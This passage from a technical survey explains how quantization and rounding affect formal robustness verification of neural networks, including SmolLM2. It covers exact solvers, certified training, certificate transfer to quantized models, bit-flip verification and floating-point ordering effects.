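The bounds can still change a little, because rounding changes the sum of the absolute values in each row. Suppose the software rounds Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ to four bits, with one scale for every 128 weights. The largest weight in a group is typically about 2.8σ, and mapping it to 7 gives a step s of about 0.4σ. Small weights are more common than large ones, so rounding moves slightly more of them towards zero than away from it. The average absolute value falls by a fraction of about s²/(24σ²), or 0.7%, which reduces SmolLM2's row sum from 36.1 to 35.9. Over the 48 successive matrices in its feed-forward layers,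 this would make the bounds about a quarter narrower. The bounds grew by a factor of 10⁷² over those layers, so the narrowing makes no practical difference.

The change that rounding makes to the margin is more likely to decide whether a proof succeeds.

### Rounding the activations

When the scale is fixed, an interval verifier rounds both endpoints. With a step of 0.25, both ends of [0.30, 0.36] round to 0.25, so the interval shrinks to a single point. The interval [0.31, 0.39] is only slightly wider, but its ends round to 0.25 and 0.50, so its width grows from 0.08 to 0.25.

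The difference is that [0.31, 0.39] contains 0.375, the boundary between numbers that round to 0.25 and numbers that round to 0.50. On a regular grid with step s, these boundaries are also s apart, and each one inside an interval adds s to the rounded width:

rounded width = s × (number of boundaries inside the interval).

A randomly placed interval of width w contains w/s rounding boundaries on average, so its average width after rounding is s × w/s = w, the same as before. For example, when s = 0.25, an interval of width 0.06 collapses to a point 76% of the time and grows to 0.25 the other 24%, which averages to 0.06.

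The next linear layer preserves this average, because the interval rule adds up radii. Take the 2,048 normalized inputs to a SmolLM2 feed-forward layer and suppose they range over ±3.5. Eight-bit rounding then has a step of about 0.028. Each input's interval is 0.002 wide, so about 7% of the inputs, or 146, contain a boundary. Those 146 now have a radius of 0.014 and the others have none. The radius of the next layer's outputs is about

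146 × 0.0176 × 0.014 ≈ 0.036,

which is what it was without rounding. With four bits, the step is 0.5 and only about eight inputs contain a boundary, but each has a radius of 0.25, and the result is again 0.036. The four-bit figure varies much more from one prompt to another because it depends on so few inputs.

Sometimes none of the input intervals contains a rounding boundary. Each then collapses to a single value, so the layer's output is constant throughout the region. Unrounded arithmetic has no comparable effect. In the four-bit case, the chance of this is about 1 in 3,700 for a single feed-forward layer, but it rises quickly as the box shrinks. Suppose the software rounds the inputs to every attention and feed-forward layer to four bits, which makes 48 roundings of 2,048 numbers each when only one token's embedding varies. A box of radius 0.000002 then has about an even chance of missing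 every boundary, in which case the perturbation would stay in the residual stream without growing.

This radius is far larger than the 10⁻⁷² that intervals needed without rounding, but at typical magnitudes the box still contains no bfloat16 input except the original.

### Clipping and uneven grids

Clipping never moves two numbers further apart, so it never widens an interval. An interval that lies entirely beyond one end of the clipping range becomes a point. One that extends past both ends becomes the whole range, which gives no information about the prompt. In the second feed-forward layer of SmolLM2, the bounds on the product of the gate and up projections reached ±210,000. Clipping would make them much narrower, but they would contain the values for every possible prompt, as they did when they reached the cap from normalization.

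Activations are also not placed at random relative to the grid, since many lie near zero, which is a grid value. If a few outliers stretch the range until the step is four times the standard deviation of the other activations, the rounding boundaries closest to zero are two standard deviations away, and few of those activations lie near one. For Gaussian values, rounding then reduces the average width of a small interval to about 43% of its width before rounding. But about 95% of those activations now round to zero, so the tighter bounds apply to a model that has lost most of its information.

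Low-bit floating-point formats have unevenly spaced grids. NVIDIA lists the non-negative values of its four-bit format as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, before scaling. The interval [4.9, 5.1] contains the rounding boundary at 5, so its endpoints round to 4 and 6 and its width grows from 0.2 to 2. Both endpoints of [5.1, 5.9] round to 6, so its width shrinks to 0. When intervals are spread evenly between two neighbouring grid values, rounding still preserves their average width, but individual widths change in larger jumps where the grid is coarse.

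### Straight lines on a staircase

Linear relaxation works well on ReLU partly because, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes, it is exact for every neuron whose input can't change sign. Rounding is a step function, so its relaxation is exact only if the function is constant over the input interval, meaning the interval contains no rounding boundary.

Otherwise the verifier has to enclose the staircase between two straight lines. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026), modern verifiers use exactly two linear constraints for each activation function, valid over its whole input interval. At a boundary, the staircase jumps by s. The upper line must be at or above the top of the jump and the lower line at or below the bottom, so the lines are at least s apart there. The lines x + s/2 and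 x − s/2 enclose the staircase and are exactly s apart.

Suppose two neurons both round x with a step of 0.25, and one output is subtracted from the other. The true difference is always zero.

| Range of x | Intervals, no rounding | Linear bounds, no rounding | Intervals, rounded | Linear bounds, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | ±1 | 0 | ±1 | ±0.25 |
| [0.31, 0.39] | ±0.08 | 0 | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |
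| [0.30, 0.36] | ±0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without rounding, linear bounds are exact in all three cases. With rounding, they are still much tighter than interval bounds when x can cross several steps, but no tighter when x can cross only one.

The slack also adds up across a layer's inputs. If all 2,048 inputs can cross a rounding boundary, half a step of slack on each adds 36 × s/2 to the radius of every output. For SmolLM2, this is about 0.5 with eight bits and 9 with four, while the outputs have a typical size of 1. The true radius was already about 0.03 after one feed-forward layer, so at eight bits the interval of nearly every input to the next layer would contain a boundary. Linear relaxation would therefore add this slack even if its earlier bounds were perfect.

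### Scales computed at run time

With a fixed scale, the rounding boundaries stay in place. If the software instead computes the scale at run time, for example as s = M/7, where M is the largest absolute value in a block, any uncertainty in M makes the boundaries uncertain too.

Suppose M lies in [3.4, 3.6], so that s lies in [0.486, 0.514], and another activation x lies in [1.20, 1.24]. If s is fixed at 0.5, x/s is between 2.40 and 2.48, which rounds to 2, and multiplying by s gives exactly 1. If s can vary over its interval, x/s is between 2.33 and 2.55, which can round to 2 or 3. Multiplying by s then gives bounds of 0.97 and 1.54, an interval of width 0.57 instead of a single value.

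Part of this width is real, because changing M can change the rounded value of x. The rest comes from interval arithmetic counting the uncertainty in s twice, once in the division and once in the multiplication, even though the two effects largely cancel. For SmolLM2, with M around 3.5 and one scale per token, the rounded intervals would be about 45% wider on average than with a fixed scale.

A verifier can avoid some of this. If all the activations in a vector share one scale, it can multiply the weights by the rounded integers first and apply the uncertain scale to the result. If every integer is fixed, only that common scale remains uncertain. With a separate scale for each block, the verifier has to add up many blocks whose scales can vary, so it loses more precision. The software may also round the scale itself to a few bits. The scale then either stays constant or jumps, and a jump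 changes the whole block at once.

### Exact verification of small quantized networks

Intervals and linear bounds both approximate the staircase function of rounding. A verifier can instead use bit-exact semantics, which model the integers that the deployed program computes. Most experiments with this approach date from 2020 to 2022 and use image classifiers with fewer than a thousand neurons.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, presented the first complete method for networks quantized to more than one bit. They wrote a formula stating that the input lies in the region, that every neuron follows its integer rule, and that the output is wrong. They represented every number as a string of bits and gave the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. A solution is an attack, and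 if the solver shows that no solution exists, the network is robust.

Their main test used a digit classifier with 890 neurons, counting the 784 inputs. The solver took a median of 18 minutes per image at six bits and almost nine hours at ten. To reach these times, the formula had to group each neuron's inputs into a balanced tree, which gives the same sum as the program's method of adding them one after another. When the formula also added them one after another, the solver exceeded its 16-hour limit on every image above six bits. Three other solvers failed even at six bits.

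In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) made this approach much faster. They first run an interval analysis on the quantized network. They chose intervals because clipping limits how far each bound can drift and makes linear methods less effective. They use the resulting ranges to simplify the formula by removing cases of the clipping function that can never occur and giving each sum only the bits it needs. They also reuse multiplications, for example by computing 6x as 3x shifted by one bit.

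On a six-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters, the median time fell from 8,803 seconds to 5. Replacing one of the solver's components was enough to bring it down to 2,798 seconds. These times leave out images that a method failed to solve, so the number of solved images is a fairer measure. With changes of up to four grey levels, that number rose from 1 to 54 out of 97, using the newer component in both cases. Much of the improvement came from interval analysis, without which the method solved 107 images across all the radii instead of 318. Removing the reuse of multiplications made almost no difference.

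*QVIP*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), replaces the logical formula with integer linear constraints. It introduces a yes-or-no variable for each level a neuron's output can take and uses interval analysis to remove unreachable levels. The next table gives the share of images each method solved within two hours on six-bit digit classifiers, using one processor thread.

| Hidden layers | Changes up to 1 grey level, SMT | Same, QVIP | Changes up to 4 grey levels, SMT | Same, QVIP |
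|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 neurons | 100% | 100% | 54.6% | 100% |
| 100 neurons | 83.7% | 100% | 0% | 80.8% |
| 64 and 32 neurons | 42% | 98% | 0% | 20.4% |

QVIP was about a hundred times faster on problems that both methods solved, but adding a second hidden layer of only 32 neurons reduced its success rate at the larger radius from 100% to 20.4%. Its encoding also grows with the number of quantization levels. At eight bits, it needs up to 256 variables per neuron, or more than six billion for SmolLM2's gate neurons on a 128-token prompt.

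#### Whether rounding makes the problem harder

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property can use bit-by-bit logic. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder than any in NP. Verifying unrounded ReLU networks is NP-complete, so Henzinger and colleagues took their result as evidence that quantized networks are harder to verify.

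Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, dispute this reading and attribute the higher complexity to the richer language for properties. But they also prove that verifying quantized networks with fixed precision remains NP-complete even with that richer language, which suggests that bit width matters as well. The hardness proof by Henzinger and colleagues uses networks whose numbers have exponentially many bits, unlike those in four-bit or eight-bit models.

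Verifying an ordinary quantized model is therefore in the same worst-case complexity class as verifying an unrounded one. The quantized model can still be harder to verify in practice, because solvers for unrounded networks can exploit long linear pieces, which rounding replaces with steps.

### Robustness at different bit widths

Giacobbe and colleagues show that a network can be robust with both more and fewer bits but not in between. With one, two and three bits after the binary point, the number 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8. If a network's answer depends on whether this number exceeds 0.3, the one-bit and three-bit versions agree with the unrounded network and the two-bit version does not. They build a small network in which the same effect makes only the middle version vulnerable, and another example in which only the middle version is robust.

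The digit classifier was also robust on some images at seven bits but vulnerable on the same images at nine and ten. Overall, though, robustness rose with the number of bits. The figures below cover the 244 of 300 images for which every run finished, with pixel changes of up to one or two grey levels.

| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits | Unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.4% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 94.7% |
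| Correct and robust | 69.7% | 86.5% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |

Most of the loss at low precision is in accuracy. The gap between the two rows stays between 2.9 and 5.3 percentage points, with no clear trend.

The QVIP experiments separate the two effects better, because the networks had nearly equal accuracy at every precision. For classifiers with 64 hidden neurons, the average radius within which an image stayed robust was 5 grey levels at four bits and 9 at six bits. These averages leave out the images that QVIP could not finish in two hours, 41 of 100 at four bits and 32 at six. The finding is compatible with the non-monotonicity that Giacobbe and colleagues reported for individual inputs, because it concerns averages, although the QVIP developers contrast the two results. Giacobbe and colleagues rounded a single trained network in several ways, whereas the QVIP developers trained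 a separate network for each bit width, with rounding already in place.

More bits did not always make verification slower. For the classifiers with two hidden layers and changes of up to six grey levels, QVIP solved 26% of the problems at four bits, 4% at six, and all of them at eight and ten. In the QVIP experiments, problems were hardest when the allowed change was close to the largest one at which the network is robust. The eight-bit and ten-bit networks were probably far enough from that limit to make the proofs easy.

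Low precision can affect other properties too. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, then computed the largest difference in predicted score that changing only a student's gender could cause. The difference was 15 points at nine and ten bits, 17 at seven and 22 at six, although the average prediction error hardly changed.

### Training with rounding in the bounds

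If ordinary networks have poor interval bounds, one can again train a network to have better ones. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) adds rounding and clipping to the interval calculation and trains on the resulting bounds. The rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere, so the slope would normally give no information about how to adjust the weights. The paper uses a standard workaround, which rounds as usual when calculating the bounds but treats the rounding function as having a slope of 1 when calculating the weight adjustments.

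The networks use eight bits for both weights and activations. The digit classifier has seven layers, and the clothing and CIFAR-10 classifiers share a five-layer design. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, mattered a great deal on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Accuracy | Certified, 1 grey level | Certified, 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
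| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, medium weight decay | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weak weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The results for digits and clothing are far better than those of the earlier exact methods, which certified 53% and 36% at four grey levels. Those methods analysed smaller networks without this training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the verifier. Lechner and colleagues' verifier is complete: it splits the input box whenever the intervals are inconclusive, and this must end because a quantized input has finitely many values. On clothing at four grey levels, splitting reduced the share of undecided images only from 19.23% to 18.51% within the limit of 20 seconds per image, so most of the improvement came from training.

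On CIFAR-10, the method gave either reasonable accuracy or some robustness, but not both, and larger networks had high accuracy but no robustness. Without quantization, training with intervals alone had reached 48.51% accuracy and 35.28% certified accuracy at a larger perturbation, ε = 8/255. The networks and tuning differed, so rounding may explain only part of the gap.

Lechner and colleagues trace the failure to clipping. During training, the interval bounds of many neurons hit the two ends of the representable range, even though the neurons' actual values stay well inside it. A small change to a weight then doesn't move the clipped bounds, so training gets no signal for how to narrow them. Treating rounding as if it had a slope of 1 doesn't help, because the flat part comes from clipping. Strong weight decay probably helps by keeping the bounds inside the range, but small weights limit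 what the network can learn. Lechner and colleagues suggest choosing the range to fit the bounds instead of the activations. A wider range would restore the signal, but with the same number of bits it would make the rounding step larger.

Two later papers combine robustness and quantization differently. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) trains against damaging changes to the weights, which serve as a smooth substitute for quantization error, instead of simulating rounding directly. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers attackers who corrupt individual bits of a quantized network. Neither approach removes the problem that Lechner and colleagues found with clipped activation bounds.

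### Checkpoints that mix formats

The networks in these experiments use fixed scales, and their layers are all quantized in much the same way. Large language models often mix several formats in one checkpoint, the file that holds the trained weights. NVIDIA describes a quantized checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, that takes up 352.3 gigabytes instead of 1,121. Many of the model's feed-forward layers consist of "experts", only a few of which run for each token. The model also combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The table lists the stored formats and the rounding an interval verifier would have to model.

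| Part of the model | Format | Rounding to model |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, output layer, attention matrices | bfloat16 | None from low-bit formats |
| Routed experts | Four-bit floating point | Depends on the hardware |
| Shared experts and Mamba matrices | Eight-bit floating point, one scale per matrix | An uneven staircase if the software also rounds activations |
| Stored keys and values for attention | Eight-bit floating point | An uneven staircase before each attention step |
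| Stored state of the Mamba layers | 16-bit floating point with stochastic rounding | A random choice between neighbouring values |

Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, so the same input can give different results. To guarantee a bound that holds for every random choice, a verifier has to round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. For a randomly placed interval, this increases the width on average by the gap between neighboring representable numbers. In this format, that gap is about 0.001 just above 1, so an interval of width 0.002 would grow by about half. The Mamba layers update their state at every token, and each update can widen the interval again.

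The routed experts have the lowest precision, and their rounding depends on the graphics card. On NVIDIA's Hopper cards, which lack native four-bit floating-point arithmetic, the software keeps the activations in 16 bits (weight-only quantization). On the newer Blackwell cards, the software also rounds the activations to four bits, by default with block scales that it computes from the largest activation in each block. The same file therefore defines a different function on each type of card, and a certificate that assumes 16-bit activations would not cover the model on a Blackwell card.

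## Carrying a certificate from the original model to its quantized version

Deployers often test or verify a model at 16 bits and then ship an 8-bit or 4-bit version. A certificate for the original does not by itself cover the shipped version, because rounding changes the scores. It can carry over if the original's margin is larger than the largest reduction rounding could cause.

### The transfer condition

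Suppose the original's margin is at least m at every point of the perturbation region, and quantization moves no score by more than e at any of those points. In the worst case, the chosen answer's score falls by e while a rival's rises by e, so the quantized model's margin is at least m − 2e. The answer therefore survives quantization whenever

m > 2e.

With scores of 10 and 7, m is 3. If e is 1.4, the scores could at worst become 8.6 and 8.4, so the first answer still wins. If e is 1.6, they could become 8.4 and 8.6, so the proof fails.

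The condition can be stricter than necessary. Rounding that lowers every score by 5 makes e equal to 5 but leaves all the margins unchanged. A verifier can avoid this by bounding the change in the margin directly. That change is never more than 2e and is often much less.

Both m and e have to hold throughout the region. Comparing the two models on test prompts gives e for those prompts only. The original certificate's m may also be too small to be useful, even when the true margin is large, because branch and bound can stop as soon as its lower bound on the margin rises above zero. A deployer who plans to quantize later should set a higher target margin for the verifier from the start.

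### Why the error is hard to bound

Take one output of a linear layer with 2,048 inputs of size 1, and store its weights with a step of 0.01, which is roughly the four-bit step estimated earlier for SmolLM2. Rounding moves each weight by at most 0.005, so the output can move by at most

2,048 × 0.005 = 10.24.

This happens only if every rounding error is as large as possible and has the sign that does the most harm. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, each has a standard deviation of 0.01/√12 ≈ 0.0029, and the output's error has a standard deviation of

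√2,048 × 0.0029 ≈ 0.13.

The worst-case error is 78 times the typical error. The original model's margin would have to exceed 20.48 with e = 10.24, but only 0.26 with e = 0.13. The actual requirement is somewhat above 0.26 because e has to cover the largest error among all the scores, which would be about 0.6 for 49,152 scores with independent errors of the typical size.

A verifier has both versions of the weights, so it can compute every rounding error exactly instead of assuming the worst case. If the layer's inputs are also known exactly, the output error is a single number, typically around 0.13. Letting each input vary by ±0.001 adds only about 0.005 to the bound. The difficulty starts at the second layer, where the two models no longer receive the same inputs.

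Write x for the original's inputs to a layer, δ for the amount by which the quantized model's inputs differ from them, W for the original weights and ΔW for their rounding errors. The outputs then differ by

(W + ΔW)(x + δ) − Wx = (W + ΔW)δ + ΔWx.

The first term propagates differences from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of rounding this layer's weights. If the software also rounds activations, each rounding can add an error of up to half a quantization step. A bound on e has to include the effect of all these errors on the network's output, and intervals don't capture how the errors cancel.

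### Analysing both networks together

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the ranges can give a loose bound on the difference, because the subtraction doesn't account for both networks receiving the same input. Suppose quantization changes a weight from 0.234 to 0.2, and its input x lies between 1 and 2. The original output lies in [0.234, 0.468] and the quantized output in [0.2, 0.4], so subtracting the original range from the quantized one gives a difference between −0.268 and 0.166. These extremes pair x = 1 in one network with x = 2 in the other. With the same x in both, the difference is −0.034x, which lies between −0.068 and −0.034.

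A joint analysis uses the formula above to bound the difference between the two models directly at every layer. For a stack of random linear layers like those considered earlier, with a weight step of 0.01 and an input box of radius r, the absolute values of the rounding errors in a row sum to about 5, and those of the weights sum to about 36. After one layer, the joint analysis bounds the difference by an interval of radius about 5r, while subtracting separate bounds gives 72r. After two layers, the joint analysis gives about 370r and subtracting separate bounds gives about 2,600r.

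The advantage is roughly 14/k after k layers, so it shrinks with depth and would disappear after 14 layers. Both bounds still grow about 36-fold per layer. Joint intervals would therefore not give a usable e for SmolLM2, although they can help considerably on a shallow network.

### QEBVerif's difference bounds

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) applies this idea to networks whose weights and activations are both rounded. It first carries difference bounds forward through the layers, either as intervals or as linear expressions in the inputs. The linear version, in the style of DeepPoly, lets more of the shared dependence cancel. After each activation, the tool intersects the joint bound with the one obtained by bounding the two networks separately and subtracting.

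If the resulting bound is too wide, QEBVerif writes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then searches for an input on which the error is too large, and this second stage makes the method complete.

The tests used ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and five digit classifiers with up to 3.96 million parameters. Weights and activations had 4, 6, 8 or 10 bits. For the digit classifiers, with pixel changes of up to three grey levels, the table gives the average width of the interval for the difference in the predicted digit's score, and the number of tasks that the linear version proved without the solver. Each network had 150 tasks, from 30 images with five candidate error bounds from 1 to 8.

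| Hidden layers | Separate, 4 bits | Joint, 4 bits | Proved, 4 bits | Separate, 8 bits | Joint, 8 bits | Proved, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 7.02 | 3.14 | 88 | 7.95 | 1.02 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 20.27 | 7.11 | 49 | 24.58 | 2.14 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 47.75 | 14.90 | 1 | 55.42 | 3.48 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 22.69 | 11.11 | 35 | 32.43 | 2.39 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 140.4 | 50.30 | 1 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 27 |

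Joint analysis makes the intervals 2 to 3 times narrower at four bits and 8 to 36 times narrower at eight. Since 2e is at least the width of the interval, each width is also roughly the smallest margin at which a certificate could carry over to the quantized model. For the largest network, this margin is about 50 at four bits and 6 at eight.

QEBVerif's difference bounds alone proved 60.19% of 2,700 tasks on one ACAS Xu network and the four smaller digit classifiers. Adding the solver raised the share proved or refuted to 85.67%, and giving the solver the difference bounds as extra constraints raised it to 88.59%. Each task had a one-hour limit and could use up to 24 processor threads.

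The tests bound the error only in the predicted class's score, but transferring a certificate also requires bounds for the other classes' scores, so each success can't be counted as a transferred certificate. Getting those bounds would mean repeating the analysis for nine more outputs in a digit classifier and tens of thousands in SmolLM2.

Joint analysis can also give wider bounds than separate subtraction. On an ACAS Xu network quantized to four bits, with the smallest input region, the average width was 0.70 with separate subtraction and 145.7 with the joint linear method. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large rounding error that their linear bounds add in every layer, which later layers magnify.

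### Zonotopes for quantization error

Handling the rounding step better can matter more than analyzing the two networks jointly. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, propagate a zonotope through each network separately and subtract the results at the end. They introduce a single rule for rounding followed by clipping, which encloses the function's entire staircase-shaped graph between two parallel lines and adds one new error term per neuron instead of two.

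A second version, the constrained zonotope, also records facts such as "this output is never negative" as linear constraints. The method then solves two linear programs for each output to find its lower and upper bounds. This takes longer but removes combinations of values that the network cannot produce.

The evaluation covers ten ACAS Xu networks, each quantized to 6, 8 and 10 bits. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. All the regions surround the same input point. The table gives the width of the difference interval, averaged over the three precisions, and includes QEBVerif's linear method, without its solver, for comparison.

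| Input change, in units of 1/256 | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Constrained zonotopes give the tightest bounds in small regions, and QEBVerif gives the tightest in large ones. Which is tighter also depends on the precision. At a change of 6/256, the constrained zonotope's width was 5.1 at six bits, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif, but at ten bits QEBVerif's width was slightly smaller, at 2.8 compared with 3.7. Unlike the zonotope rule, QEBVerif adds half a step of error to every neuron in the quantized network even when the rounded value is constant over the region, which probably explains why it does badly with few bits and small regions.

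The weakness of separate propagation shows at 19/256, where the widths of both kinds of zonotope varied by less than 0.3% between six and ten bits. Nearly all of that width comes from the input region rather than from quantization. Debbas and colleagues tried to cancel some of the input's effect by giving both zonotopes the same input variables. The average width stayed at about 361, probably because most of the width came from error terms added later, which the two networks do not share.

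Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds on average, nearly 300 times less than QEBVerif, and constrained zonotopes took 0.4 seconds. But even the best average interval width in the table, 1.4, is too wide for most purposes. The loosest error bound in QEBVerif's own ACAS Xu tests was ±0.4, and proving it requires an interval no wider than 0.8.

### Correcting answers at run time

A deployer can also let the two models disagree and catch the disagreements as they occur. CoMPAQt, a system described in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (2025), does this by computing a threshold d_c for each class c. The threshold is the largest margin by which the quantized network can choose c on an input that the original classifies differently. If the quantized network chooses c by more than d_c, the original must agree. Otherwise the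 system treats the answer as doubtful.

The check takes one comparison per input because the quantized network already produces the margin. If e holds for all inputs, the threshold is at most 2e, by the same argument as the transfer condition. The threshold can be much smaller because it depends only on inputs where the two networks' answers differ.

d_c is hard to compute because it covers every possible input, not just a region around one. An exact description of one ReLU rounded to b bits needs b + 2 yes-or-no variables. CoMPAQt replaces the steps created by rounding with a sloping band and keeps at most two of these variables. It also adds bounds on the differences between matching neurons in the two networks. The resulting threshold may be too high, which is safe but sends more inputs for correction. In an example with two classes, the exact thresholds were 10.3 and 7.3, and raising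 them to 45 and 15 would have marked almost half of the input space as doubtful.

CoMPAQt has two ways of dealing with a doubtful answer.

1. It can rerun the input on networks of increasing precision until one produces an answer that is guaranteed to match the original's. The final answer then matches on every possible input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report that this reduces computational cost 3.8-fold on average compared with the floating-point network.
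2. It can try several low-bit networks and, if none gives a guaranteed match, return an answer with a warning. In tests this gave 99.994% agreement and a 4.1-fold reduction in cost.

Ordinary quantized networks were 1.4 times as efficient as the first mechanism but did not always match the original, even on the test sets. The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks on two tabular datasets, MNIST digits, and ACAS Xu.

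The 100% guarantee is more useful for transfer than a bound on e, because a system that always gives the original's answer inherits every robustness certificate the original has, however small the proved margin. The system helps deployers who quantize to save computation or power more than those who quantize to save memory, since the device must also store the higher-precision versions. The method is also far from usable on language models. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that the problem's complexity grows exponentially with the number of neurons times the number of bits, and SmolLM2 would need a threshold for every token it can output.

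### Flipped bits in stored weights

Rounding is a known, fixed change to the weights, but an attacker or a hardware fault can change them again after deployment. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may hold a model's weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* presents BFAVerifier, a tool for proving that such flips cannot change a network's answer.

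BFAVerifier checks whether the network's answer stays the same for every input in the region and every permitted set of flipped bits, whereas input robustness keeps the weights fixed. By default, the attacker can alter one weight or bias. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, but flipping the top bit of an eight-bit weight stored as 85 turns it into −43, a change of 128 steps. A bound on quantization error therefore does not cover flipped bits.

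The simplest method is to verify a separate network for each possible flip. For a four-bit SmolLM2, that would mean almost seven billion networks. BFAVerifier instead gives the attacked weight a range and runs a DeepPoly-style analysis once for the whole range. A four-bit weight of −1 can become 7, −5, −3 or −2, so the range runs from −5 to 7 and includes values that no single flip produces. The tool can split the range to reduce the resulting imprecision, and it falls back on a mixed-integer linear program when the bounds are inconclusive.

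The method was up to 30 times faster than checking bit flips one at a time. The tests covered one to four flipped bits in digit-recognition and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and four to eight bits per weight. The activations were not in low-bit formats.

Quantization may make a model more robust to bit flips in its weights. Flipping one exponent bit can make a floating-point weight enormous, while a low-bit integer weight stays within a small range whichever bit flips. We can therefore infer little about the quantized model from a result for the original, whether that result is positive or negative, and the proof has to start from the bits the device stores.

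### Estimating disagreement by sampling

When no useful bound on e is available, a deployer can still estimate how often two models disagree. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model before and after a compiler has optimized it. The method runs both versions on random inputs from a stated distribution and counts how often their answers differ. It stops when there is enough evidence that the disagreement rate is either below a chosen threshold or above it by more than a set amount. If neither becomes clear within a fixed number of draws, the result is inconclusive.

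Li and colleagues ran 840 checks with a threshold of one disagreement per thousand inputs. They used 20 original inputs for each of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and repeated the checks for two compilers. The method accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided, after a median of 13,312 draws. With the usual error limit of 1% per check, about eight of the 840 could be false acceptances on average. One compiler, TensorRT, used 32-bit floating point in these checks, so its results measure the effect of compiler optimization, not low-bit rounding. The paper's quantization experiments measure how much noise a single model tolerates, not whether two models agree.

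The method applies to any two models that a deployer can run, and one of the experiments resembles quantization. Li and colleagues made a 20% relative change to one layer of an image classifier, which changed only one answer on 1,000 test images. Within the neighbourhoods of 30 images, however, the rate at which the altered model lost the image's correct label while the original kept it rose from 0.025% to 0.21%, and the method rejected the altered model on 16 of the 30. Agreement on a test set is therefore weak evidence that two models agree on nearby inputs.

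For SmolLM2, sampling would take about two minutes at 100 trillion operations per second, with two versions each run 13,312 times on a 128-token prompt. Acceptance would give a statistical guarantee, not a proof, that random changes rarely cause the versions to disagree on the next token.

### When to transfer and when to verify directly

With weight-only quantization, verifying the quantized model directly is usually better, because the verifier that worked on the original can run on it with about the same amount of computation. Transferring the certificate would require the original proof and a second analysis of both networks, and adding the bounds from the proof and the analysis would lose precision.

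Transfer is worthwhile when the proof for the original took a lot of computation, its margin is large, and several quantized versions will ship. The deployer can reuse m and compute only a new e for each version. Transfer works better when the network is shallow and the rounding is fine. QEBVerif's bounds on the digit classifiers, for example, were far better at eight bits than at four. Transfer is easier still when only the last layer is rounded, because no error from earlier layers passes through the network.

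The choice is harder with four-bit activations, because direct linear bounds and any bound on e both lose precision at every rounding step. On a small network, an exact method can verify the quantized version without going through the original. If the deployer can occasionally run the network at higher precision, CoMPAQt's first mechanism avoids the problem by returning the original's answer.

Many deployers have only test results for the original model, and these don't give a value of m for a region. It makes sense to repeat the tests on the quantized model, which also takes less compute to run. SmolLM2 is in this position because plain intervals give it no certificate over a useful region, so it has none to transfer yet.

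## When the deployed arithmetic differs from the verified arithmetic

Two machines can load the same weights, receive the same prompt and still compute different scores. Floating-point hardware rounds after nearly every operation, and the errors depend on the number format and the order of operations. Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, so a correct proof about that model may not hold for the program that runs.

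### A sum that depends on its order

In float16, a 16-bit floating-point format, the result of 2,048 + 1 − 2,048 depends on the order of operations. Float16 values just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so 2,049 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it to 2,048. Adding 1 first therefore gives 0, while subtracting 2,048 first gives the correct answer, 1. Formats with more bits have the same problem at larger numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic, where the problem appears at 2⁵³.

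Each output of a linear layer in SmolLM2-1.7B is a sum of 2,048 or 8,192 products. Even ten numbers can be grouped for pairwise addition in over 34 million ways. A graphics card splits each sum among many threads and then combines their partial results. The split depends on the card, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on some systems it changes from run to run.

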